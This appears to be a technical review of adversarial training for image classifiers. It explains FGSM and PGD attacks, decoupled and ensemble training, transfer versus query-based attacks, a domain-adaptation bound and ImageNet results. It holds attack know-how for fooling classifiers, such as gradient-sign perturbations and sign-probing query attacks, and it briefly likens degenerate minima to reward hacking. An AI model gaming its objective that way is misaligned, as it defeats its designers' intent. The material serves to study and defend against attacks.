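# Adversarial training on perturbations from a surrogate attack: what it protects against and why query-based search still succeeds

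## Background: training on adversarial examples, and two ways to attack a model from outside

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool with altered inputs. The defender perturbs training inputs the way an attacker might, keeps the correct labels, and trains the classifier on the result. Defenders can't know in advance which attacks a deployed model will face, so they often generate these perturbations with a surrogate, which may be a different model, an attack that needs less computation, or both. The trained classifier can resist some attackers well but remain vulnerable to others, especially those who query the finished model and learn from its outputs.

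### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. The scores also depend on the model's weights θ, a large set of numbers. Training adjusts θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over examples x whose correct label y is known. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is near zero when the model assigns y a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

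Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss. We can also hold θ fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input x, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.007, according to the sign of the gradient. This is roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person could not see the change. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

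An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within an allowed set of changes, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain why such a small change is enough. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, with weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. Each input moves by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has many pixels. Neural networks are not linear, but the researchers argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

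The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to an input, so its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to any one pixel. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. These norms work well for images but poorly for other data, such as text and malware, because an altered sentence has to keep its meaning and altered malware has to run.

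### Two attacks and one objective

The panda attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step of the full size allowed:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were linear in x, no change within the ℓ∞ budget could do more damage. Because the loss curves, several small steps usually do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a step of size α and, whenever a step leaves the allowed set, moves the point back to the nearest place inside it (the operation Π):

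$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attack commonly starts from a random point inside the budget. *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives the now common training settings of ten steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for defence as well as attack. They trained a model on the average of its losses on each clean input and the FGSM version of that input, which they recomputed as the weights changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

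Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal that such training approximates. With S for the set of allowed perturbations δ, and E for the average over the data, the defender wants to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst allowed change to a given input, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights for which even the worst change does little harm. A model with nearly zero loss on this objective would resist every allowed perturbation, no matter which algorithm the attacker used to search for one.

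That guarantee depends on computing the "max" exactly, which nobody does for a deep network. Training instead uses whatever perturbation the chosen attack finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the method as an approximation whose quality depends on the strength of the training attack, the number of random restarts, the shape of the allowed set and the capacity of the model.

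To test how good the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated, higher peaks in the loss that PGD does not find. The conjecture leaves out attacks that do not follow gradients.

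A second gap is that even a perfect solution of the inner problem can miss an adversarial example, because the perturbation that raises the loss most does not always change the label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which a classifier with two inputs computes three scores, −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first label is correct. With a budget of 0.8, the move that raises cross-entropy most is (0, 0.8). It leaves scores of 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. A diagonal move of the same length, about 0.57 in each coordinate, lowers the first score to 0.43 and raises the third to 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third label instead.

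### What the attacker knows and may do

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a white-box attacker as one with access to the training algorithm, the architecture, the training data, the random numbers used in training and the final weights. Such an attacker can run PGD directly on the target model, the one the defender has deployed. Few real attackers have this much access, but defenders test against this attacker because it is the worst case.

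An attacker with black-box access works from outside, without the weights, and there are two ways to go about it.

A transfer attack does not require querying the target. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, computes adversarial examples on it with white-box methods, and sends them to the target. These examples often fool the target too, and one explanation is that models built for the same task learn decision boundaries that partly coincide. In Tramèr and colleagues' threat model, this attacker may know the target's architecture and training procedure and draw data from the same source. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who must evade a victim's detector without being able to test against it first.

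In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the target model and uses the outputs to decide what to try next, for instance by keeping random changes that lower the score of the correct label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides these attacks into score-based, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, and decision-based, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Suya and colleagues add a middle case, common in commercial services, where the attacker sees scores for only the top few labels. According to NIST's taxonomy, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The operator's rate limit, the price of each query, or the wish to avoid suspicion can restrict how many queries an attacker sends. None of these limits applies to someone who owns a device with the model sealed inside encrypted hardware, who can query it indefinitely.

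Many attackers would combine the two methods. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that start from a transferred perturbation and refine it with queries, or that use the target's outputs to make the surrogate model a better copy.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticised the use of "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for differing sets of assumptions. Definitions still differ. NIST, for example, assumes that a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, whereas Tramèr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it.

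Researchers also disagree about which attackers a defence should be designed to stop. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a convincing threat model must let the attacker at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, regard white-box access as unrealistic and assume a much weaker attacker, who computes perturbations on publicly available models but cannot train a new one or run a long series of queries. They leave out stronger attackers because an operator can counter them in other ways, by keeping the weights secret, returning labels without scores, limiting the rate of queries and watching for odd patterns. On this view, adversarial training does not need to stop query attacks as long as these other controls work.

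### Two senses of "surrogate"

Attackers and defenders both use surrogate models, but a defender can train on perturbations from either of two kinds of substitute.

The perturbations used in adversarial training can be computed on a different model from the one being trained. Sitawarin and colleagues run PGD against three or four public models and train their own network on the results, together with the clean images. This is called decoupled adversarial training. The perturbations don't depend on the weights of the model being trained, so training cannot make the perturbations weaker. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training is only partly decoupled, because it alternates between computing perturbations on fixed models and on the model being trained.

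The substitute can also be a surrogate attack, an algorithm that stands in for the attacks expected after deployment. The classic example is using FGSM in place of PGD. In security work, the surrogate is often less realistic as well as faster to compute. A defender of a malware detector may perturb the list of numbers that describes a program, although no working program corresponds to the perturbed list. NIST reports that attacks adapted from continuous data such as images tend to produce such infeasible examples. Using a fast, simple attack on the model being trained also risks gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become a poor guide for attacks although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

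A defender can make either kind of substitution alone or both together. Ensemble adversarial training makes both, because it trains on single-step perturbations computed mostly on other models.

A defender can make the perturbations once and store them, or recompute them during training. White-box adversarial training requires recomputing them, since each update to the weights changes which perturbation is worst. When the source is a fixed model, the defender can prepare every perturbation beforehand. Sitawarin and colleagues compare the time each approach takes. If one epoch (one pass through the data) of white-box adversarial training takes time T, fifty epochs take 50T. Their own method takes 16T to generate the perturbations and then 0.2T per epoch, or 26T for fifty epochs, and a defender who trains several models spends the 16T only once.

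Training time is the first reason defenders accept substitutes. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that the time per epoch of PGD training grows linearly with the number of inner steps. Some faster methods keep the same source of perturbations. For example, "free" adversarial training, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses, replays each batch several times and uses one gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Other methods change the attack, as in the single-step training that *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) aims to improve.

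A defender also cannot know which surrogate model a transfer attacker will pick. A query attacker's perturbations do not exist during training, because they depend on the finished model's outputs. The defender could simulate a query attack inside the training loop, but at hundreds of queries per image, this would require far more computation than PGD.

White-box adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. Sitawarin and colleagues compare networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is 96.3% with no defence, 85.3% for the best public model with white-box adversarial training, and 96.1% for their own model. The 11-point drop matters to an operator whose users are mostly honest, because most of the inputs it receives are unperturbed. In 2026, *Mitigating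 Error Amplification* still describes the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as significant for both single-step and multi-step training.

### What a robustness figure measures

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies correctly. Researchers compute attack success rate in two ways. Tramèr and colleagues use the model's error rate over all attacked inputs, including those it misclassifies without an attack. Many evaluations of black-box attacks use only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. For a model with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, the first method gives a success rate of 54.2% and the second about 47.5%.

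Those accuracies belong to a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step PGD. They attacked it in several ways, always with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale:

| Attack | Model on which the attacker computed it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
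| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

This network's measured accuracy under a PGD attack is 86% when the attack is transferred from a poorly matched surrogate model, and 46% when the attack has white-box access and takes more steps. Neither figure is the network's true worst case. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. NIST describes how stronger attacks have often broken defences that did well in weak evaluations.

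*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for robustness evaluations, recommends that researchers state the threat model and every attack setting, and plot the attack's success rate across a range of perturbation budgets instead of reporting it at only one. It also recommends checking that the success rate rises with the budget and that iterative attacks beat single-step ones. If either check fails, the attack is probably flawed.

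An evaluation against query attacks also needs to specify the query budget, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the maximum number of queries the adversary can send. Experiments on classifiers usually count it per attacked input. An operator can enforce a limit on queries, so it is easier to justify than a limit on the attacker's computing time, which *Obfuscated Gradients* dismisses as artificial. But accuracy under attack still depends heavily on the limit. Sitawarin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network, with no added query defence, against the Square attack, a score-based random search. Its accuracy was 55.2% when the attacker had 100 queries per image and 8.8% when the attacker had 1,000.

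## Theory: what training on a fixed source of perturbations can guarantee

If the defender runs the training attack on the model being trained, the model's weights also affect how damaging the perturbations are. Training can therefore lower the loss either by classifying perturbed inputs better or by weakening the perturbations. Computing the perturbations on fixed outside models prevents the latter. A theorem shows that the resulting robustness carries over to new transfer attacks under conditions that are hard to check, but it guarantees almost nothing against an attacker who queries the finished model.

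### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr and colleagues wrote down the problem that a defender actually solves when FGSM stands in for the inner maximum:

$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(h(x_{\text{FGSM}}),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here h is the model, and x_FGSM depends on h because the attack uses h's own gradient. If the defender chooses h from a flexible enough family, this problem has at least two very different kinds of solution. In one, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss, so the FGSM loss and the true maximum are both close to zero. This is the robust model the defender wanted. In the other,

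$$L\big(h(x_{\text{FGSM}}),\, y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Damaging perturbations still exist within the budget, but the loss surface curves so sharply around each input that FGSM can no longer find them by following the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low whether the model is robust or has reached a degenerate minimum, so the defender can't use it to tell which has happened.

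Here the FGSM perturbations become so weak that even undefended models easily classify the perturbed inputs correctly. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. It differs from ordinary overfitting, which would produce a model that resists familiar FGSM perturbations and fails on others.

The degenerate solution requires curvature. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is linear up to its final step. Training therefore cannot weaken the attack on that model. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST as the ratio of the loss from FGSM to the loss from a strong iterative attack. For one convolutional network, the ratio fell from 17% before adversarial training to 0% after it. Even for a fully connected network that stayed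 close to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%.

It is less obvious why training ends up there. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent on the FGSM objective does not account for how the attack will respond to a change in the weights, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. So training does not directly optimize for weights that spoil the attack. Pan (2026) offers a more recent explanation in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and observed a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch while it continued to resist FGSM.

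Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones raised or lowered the training loss by at most 7.5%, but it destroyed 69–77% of the robustness to PGD. No barrier in the training loss separates the two solutions. On this account, the weights drift into the degenerate region because the loss is nearly flat in that direction and does almost nothing to pull them back. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' argument, although it suggests one connected plateau instead of two separate valleys.

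*SORA* (2026) lists several remedies for single-step training, including a random starting point for FGSM, which prevented the collapse in some earlier work. A random start worked less well for Tramèr and colleagues on MNIST. Their network correctly classified over 90% of the randomised single-step examples but only 18% of the 20-step PGD examples.

### Taking the perturbations from outside

Suppose instead that the defender computes perturbations δ₁(x), …, δₖ(x) on k other models whose weights never change. The objective becomes ordinary supervised learning on a larger dataset:

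$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(h(x+\delta_i(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

None of the δᵢ depends on h, so the only way to lower the loss on a perturbed picture is to classify it better. This removes the degenerate minimum. (Ensemble adversarial training, which is only partly decoupled, removes it only in part.)

Training on fixed perturbations also minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because each x + δᵢ(x) is just one of the allowed perturbed inputs. Making this bound small doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is small. A flexible network could classify all k stored versions of an image correctly and fail on points between them. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes a similar failure in networks trained on clean and FGSM examples, which overfit to those two kinds of input and generalise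 weakly to other attacks.

So a guarantee needs an extra assumption about how future attacks resemble the stored ones.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on one or more source distributions and then applied to a different target distribution. Tramèr and colleagues treat each attack as a distribution. A sample from 𝒜ᵢ is a random labelled image perturbed with the i-th fixed attack, with its label unchanged. The future attacker's examples come from a distribution 𝒜* of the same form. Informally, they prove that a model robust to the training attacks has bounded error on a future attack, as long as that attack is not "much stronger" on average.

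The formal version assumes that the defender trains only on perturbations from the k fixed sources, with N/k independent samples from each. Write R̂(h) for the average loss on those N samples and R(h, 𝒜*) for the expected loss on the future attack. If the functions involved are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − η, every model h in the family H satisfies

$$\big|\hat{R}(h) - R(h, \mathcal{A}^*)\big| \;\le\; \text{disc}_H(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N(H) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

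The last term covers bad luck in sampling and shrinks as N grows. The middle term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well models in H can fit random noise, and Tramèr and colleagues take it to shrink with N as well. The first term is the discrepancy:

$$\text{disc}_H = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2 \in H}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}[h_1 = h_2] - \Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}[h_1 = h_2]\Big|$$

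The discrepancy distance between the training attacks and the future attack is small if any two models in the hypothesis class H agree about as often on the future attack's examples as on the training attacks'. Tramèr and colleagues interpret this condition to mean that if the training attacks hurt one model much more than another, the future attack should too.

The bound is a corollary of a theorem in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013). More data does not remove the discrepancy in their analysis, so even with unlimited samples, the theorem guarantees only that source and target error differ by at most the discrepancy.

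Some of the theorem's conditions are not very restrictive for a defender. It requires a bounded loss, so it applies to the error rate or a capped loss but not to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues also include a term for sources and targets that follow different labelling rules. Tramèr and colleagues leave this term out, which is reasonable if perturbations are too small to change what an image shows.

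The assumption that the discrepancy is small is harder to accept. The discrepancy is symmetric, so even a weak attack can have a large one if it is of an unfamiliar kind, and "not much stronger" only loosely summarizes the formal condition. The discrepancy is also measured on the worst pair of models in H. Suppose the training attacks and the future attack never produce the same image, and H contains two networks that agree on every image from the training attacks and disagree on every image from the future attack. The discrepancy is then 1, so the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. Flexible model families contain such pairs, and they are also the families in which the degenerate minimum appears.

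Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced this discrepancy distance and showed how to estimate it from samples of both distributions. A defender has samples from the training attacks but none from an attack that doesn't exist yet, so can't estimate the distance this way. The paper's adaptation bound is also useful only if the best models for the source and the target make nearly the same predictions.

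The theorem therefore helps show that protection depends on how closely the training attacks resemble future ones, but it is less useful for computing a numerical guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger formal guarantees were out of reach for tasks the size of ImageNet and turned to experiments. Sitawarin and colleagues later treated the choice of sources as a game between the defender and a transfer attacker.

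### An attacker who waits for the finished weights

Tramèr and colleagues aimed their theorem and their experiments at transfer attackers, and they left query attacks to future work.

The theorem requires a distribution 𝒜* that is the same for every model the defender might end up with. A query attacker's examples depend on both the image and the model h, so the same algorithm run on the same image can return a different example if the weights change. Each possible model therefore has its own distribution, and there is no single 𝒜* to use in the theorem.

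The inequality still holds if one waits until training ends and then inserts the distribution that belongs to the finished model, because the future attack enters the right-hand side only through the discrepancy. But nobody could have bounded that discrepancy beforehand. In Zhang and colleagues' version, it is by definition at least as large as the gap in error on the finished model. If the training attacks fool the model 5% of the time and a query attack fools it 90% of the time, the discrepancy is at least 0.85, so the bound is true but useless because it does not rule out the 90% rate.

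The two attackers correspond to two different quantities:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(h(x+\delta_i(x)),\,y)\big]}_{\text{average case, } \delta_i \text{ fixed in advance}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(h(x+\delta),\,y)\big]}_{\text{adaptive, } \delta \text{ chosen after } h}$$

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) bounds the worst-case error rather than the error on a fixed source of perturbations, because the distribution of attacked inputs depends on the model. A query attacker with a limited budget causes an error between these two, and more queries bring it closer to the worst case. The gap between the two errors can be as large as possible. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports a model whose accuracy barely changed under a transfer attack even though its true adversarial accuracy was 0%.

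*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) bounds the risk averaged over perturbations, a deliberate choice that gives tight bounds a learner can minimise directly. But this average can be low even when a few perturbations around each image are damaging, and an attacker who can search needs to find only one of them.

A guarantee against an adaptive attacker has to cover every input the attacker is allowed to use. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines a threat model as the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for x, and measures the largest loss over that set. If the attacker's set T lies inside the set S that the defender trained against, the largest loss over T can't exceed the largest loss over S. By this definition, a query attacker who stays within the defender's ε is foreseen,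 and a model with low worst-case loss over all perturbations within ε would stop the attack.

A fixed source does not establish low loss over the full budget. It covers a handful of points, x and the k stored perturbations, so everything else within ε counts as unforeseen. For unforeseen attacks, Dai and colleagues prove a bound of the form

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert \varphi(x_1) - \varphi(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

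where φ computes the network's internal features, σ limits how quickly the final layer responds to a change in those features, and ρ limits how quickly the loss responds to the output. The guarantee now depends on features that move little anywhere in the attacker's set. Low error on the stored perturbations doesn't establish that. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty on feature movement during training.

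Another option is to consult the attack repeatedly as the model changes. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies a learner that doesn't know which perturbations are allowed. It can submit its current predictor and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which returns a successful perturbation or confirms that none exists. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) presents guarantees for this setting and lower bounds on the number of oracle calls required. In one construction, the minimum is half the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. No real attack is a perfect oracle, but white-box adversarial training also attacks the current model as it changes, which decoupled training does not do.

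### A worked example with two features

A linear model is enough to show the difference between the two attackers. Suppose the target computes f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ and classifies the input correctly when this score is positive. At x = (0.2, 0.3) the score is 0.3. An attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1.

The transfer attacker's surrogate has positive weights on both features, but the second weight has the wrong sign. To lower the score, the attacker reduces both features, moving the input to (0.1, 0.2). The change in the first feature lowers the target's score by 0.3, but the change in the second raises it by 0.1. The final score is 0.1, so the prediction is still correct. A defender who had used this surrogate to make training data would count the model as robust at this point.

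The true worst case moves the first feature down and the second up, to (0.1, 0.4), where the score is −0.1 and the prediction is wrong. An attacker who can see scores finds it with four queries:

| Query | Input | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.30 | The baseline |
| 2 | (0.21, 0.30) | 0.33 | Raising the first feature raises the score |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.31) | 0.29 | Raising the second feature lowers the score |
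| 4 | (0.10, 0.40) | −0.10 | The attack succeeds |

An attacker who sees only labels would learn nothing from the two probes, since the label doesn't change. With two features, the attacker can still try all four corners of the allowed square, but with n features there are 2ⁿ corners, which is too many to try when n is large.

The same calculation works for any linear target with weights w. Write ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the weights' absolute values. The surrogate moves every feature by ε in the direction that it predicts will lower the score. Where its sign is right, the score falls by ε|wᵢ|. Where it is wrong, the score rises by the same amount. If the surrogate has the right sign on a share p of the total weight magnitude, then

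$$\text{fall in score} = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\, p - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 (1-p) = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\,(2p-1)$$

The worst-case perturbation lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. In the example, ‖w‖₁ is 4 and p is 3/4, so the transferred perturbation lowers the score by 0.2 and the worst-case one lowers it by 0.4. Any input with a clean score between those two values withstands this transfer attack but not an attacker who finds the signs of w. Transfer alone would overcome the score of 0.3 only if p were above 7/8.

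At p = 1/2 the perturbation does nothing, which is roughly what happens with random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. Its error on FGSM examples was 86.2%, only slightly lower than the 89.4% of a network with no such training.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive the general form in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. When the loss is close to linear over the allowed changes, a transferred perturbation raises it by the inner product of the perturbation with the target's gradient. The largest possible increase is ε times a norm of that gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the ratio of the two increases is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The corresponding ratio in the example is 2p − 1. A defender can therefore reduce the damage from transfer by shrinking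 the target's gradient, which helps against every attacker, or by turning it away from the surrogate's gradient, which helps only against that surrogate.

### What the example leaves out

The example holds the weights fixed, but training would change them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression, training on the exact worst case subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin (the score in favour of the correct label), which creates pressure to shrink every weight. Training on the fixed surrogate's perturbation instead subtracts ε(w₁ + w₂), which can be reduced by shrinking w₁ or by pushing w₂ further below zero. With weights (3, −3) and a constant added to keep the clean score at 0.3, the surrogate's perturbation has no effect, but the worst-case drop in the score grows from 0.4 to 0.6. A fixed source can therefore push a weight in the opposite direction from worst-case training, though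 whether this happens in real training depends on the rest of the data, because w₂ also has to fit clean inputs. Adding a surrogate with the other sign on the second feature would counter this, but a defender with three or four surrogates covers only a few of the 2ⁿ sign patterns.

The linear model also leaves out curvature. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the signs estimated from tiny probes stay correct for the full step. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker may have to probe again after each step. Masked gradients can mislead a query attacker that relies on small probes, just as they mislead FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues suggest taking a small random step first and estimating the gradient from there.

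Learning all n signs one feature at a time takes n + 1 queries, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, put n at 268,203 for ImageNet. A limit of a few thousand queries per image would stop that attack, but an attacker doesn't need every sign. If the attacker knows the signs of weights that make up a share q of ‖w‖₁ and guesses the rest at random, a linear model's score falls by qε‖w‖₁ on average. For three image networks, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the right signs on the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients were enough to cause about 70% misclassification. Their attack flips the signs of large blocks of pixels at once and keeps the flips that raise the loss. It fooled a standard MNIST network with 12 queries on average, whereas probing the 784 pixels one at a time would have taken 785 queries just to learn the signs.

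## Experiments on image classifiers with transferred attacks

The guarantee for decoupled training depends on how closely future attacks resemble the training attacks, which experiments can measure afterwards but nobody can compute in advance. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers that resisted existing transfer attacks, but within two years newer transfer attacks fooled the same classifiers about 80% of the time. A later method, PubDef, resisted a much larger collection of transfer attacks, as long as the defender took perturbations from models trained in several different ways.

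### Single-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier trained Inception v3, Google's image classifier, on ImageNet photographs perturbed with a variant of FGSM. This attack takes one gradient step towards whichever of the 1,000 classes the model considers least likely. The trained model resisted this attack but not multi-step attacks. The researchers concluded that the model should also be safe from attackers who lacked its weights, because multi-step examples rarely transferred between models.

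Tramèr and colleagues tested that conclusion on 10,000 images with ε = 16/256. On single-step examples computed from its own gradients, the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an undefended copy. On examples computed on a different model, Inception v4, the error rates were 36.3% and 43.8%. Adversarial training therefore lowered the error rate by 43 percentage points against attacks using the model's own gradients, but by only 7.5 points against those using another model's. In a wider set of transferred attacks, the most effective one produced an error rate of 40.8%.

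An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them. When the outsider does better, the likely cause is gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues therefore designed an attack that moves away from the input before it computes a gradient. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on an ordinary single step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(h(x'),y)\big)$$

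Here z is Gaussian noise. The ImageNet experiments used the least-likely-class version of the second step. With α set to half of ε, the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps caused only 58.3% errors, so a random first step was more useful on this model than one that followed the gradient. On the undefended Inception v3, two gradient steps did better, as usual, causing 86.3% errors compared with 80.0% for the random-step attack.

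The random-step attack shows that the model only appeared robust. However, the attack needs the target's gradient and its examples transfer poorly, so a transfer attacker would do better with plain FGSM.

### Perturbations from a rotating set of models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. For each training batch, they picked a model at random, either the one in training or one of two or three fixed, pre-trained models, and computed single-step perturbations on it. They trained one Inception v3 with two fixed models, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, and another with those two plus Inception ResNet v2, a larger network. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 with two fixed models.

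They held out three other models for the test: Inception v4, another 50-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNet. They ran five attack algorithms on each held-out model and on all three together, which gave 20 transfer attacks. The last column below gives the error rate under the most damaging of the 20.

| Model and training | Error on clean images | Error on its own single-step examples | Error under the worst transferred attack |
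|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two outside sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three outside sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two outside sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

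For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred attack now added only about 7 percentage points to the clean error. The method also slightly reduced clean accuracy and slowed training, which took 280 epochs for Inception v3 instead of 187.

Moving from single-step training to two outside sources lowered Inception v3's worst transferred error by 6.8 points. Adding the third source lowered it by another 0.6 points, which could be sampling error on 10,000 images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from decoupling the perturbations from the model in training, and that diversity among the sources added little. One outside model is enough to supply perturbations that training cannot weaken, and those from a second or third similar model are mostly redundant.

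The ImageNet comparison does not fully separate the effects of the perturbations' independence and variety, because going from no outside sources to two changes both. A smaller MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues separates them better. When they trained one network with a single outside source of the same architecture, its worst transferred error fell from 10.8% to 6.6%. With three outside sources, it was 6.5%. A second architecture's error fell from 8.9% to 6.8% with one source but was 8.8% with three. That network randomly drops input pixels during training, which already varies the perturbations.

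Measurements of gradient masking also support the explanation. On an undefended Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack did. Single-step training reduced this to 7%. It was 13% with two outside sources and 18% with three, at which point the model's own gradients were almost as informative as an undefended model's. That may explain part of the jump from 30.0% to 43.3% in the table. The network with three outside sources saw fewer of its own perturbations in training, and the attacker also got better directions from its gradients.

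None of these models resisted white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step. Tramèr and colleagues considered this tolerable because such examples rarely transferred. FGSM was their strongest transfer attack, and attacking the three held-out models together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. Soon afterwards, other attacks transferred better than FGSM, and attacking several models together worked better than attacking them individually.

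### The NIPS 2017 contest

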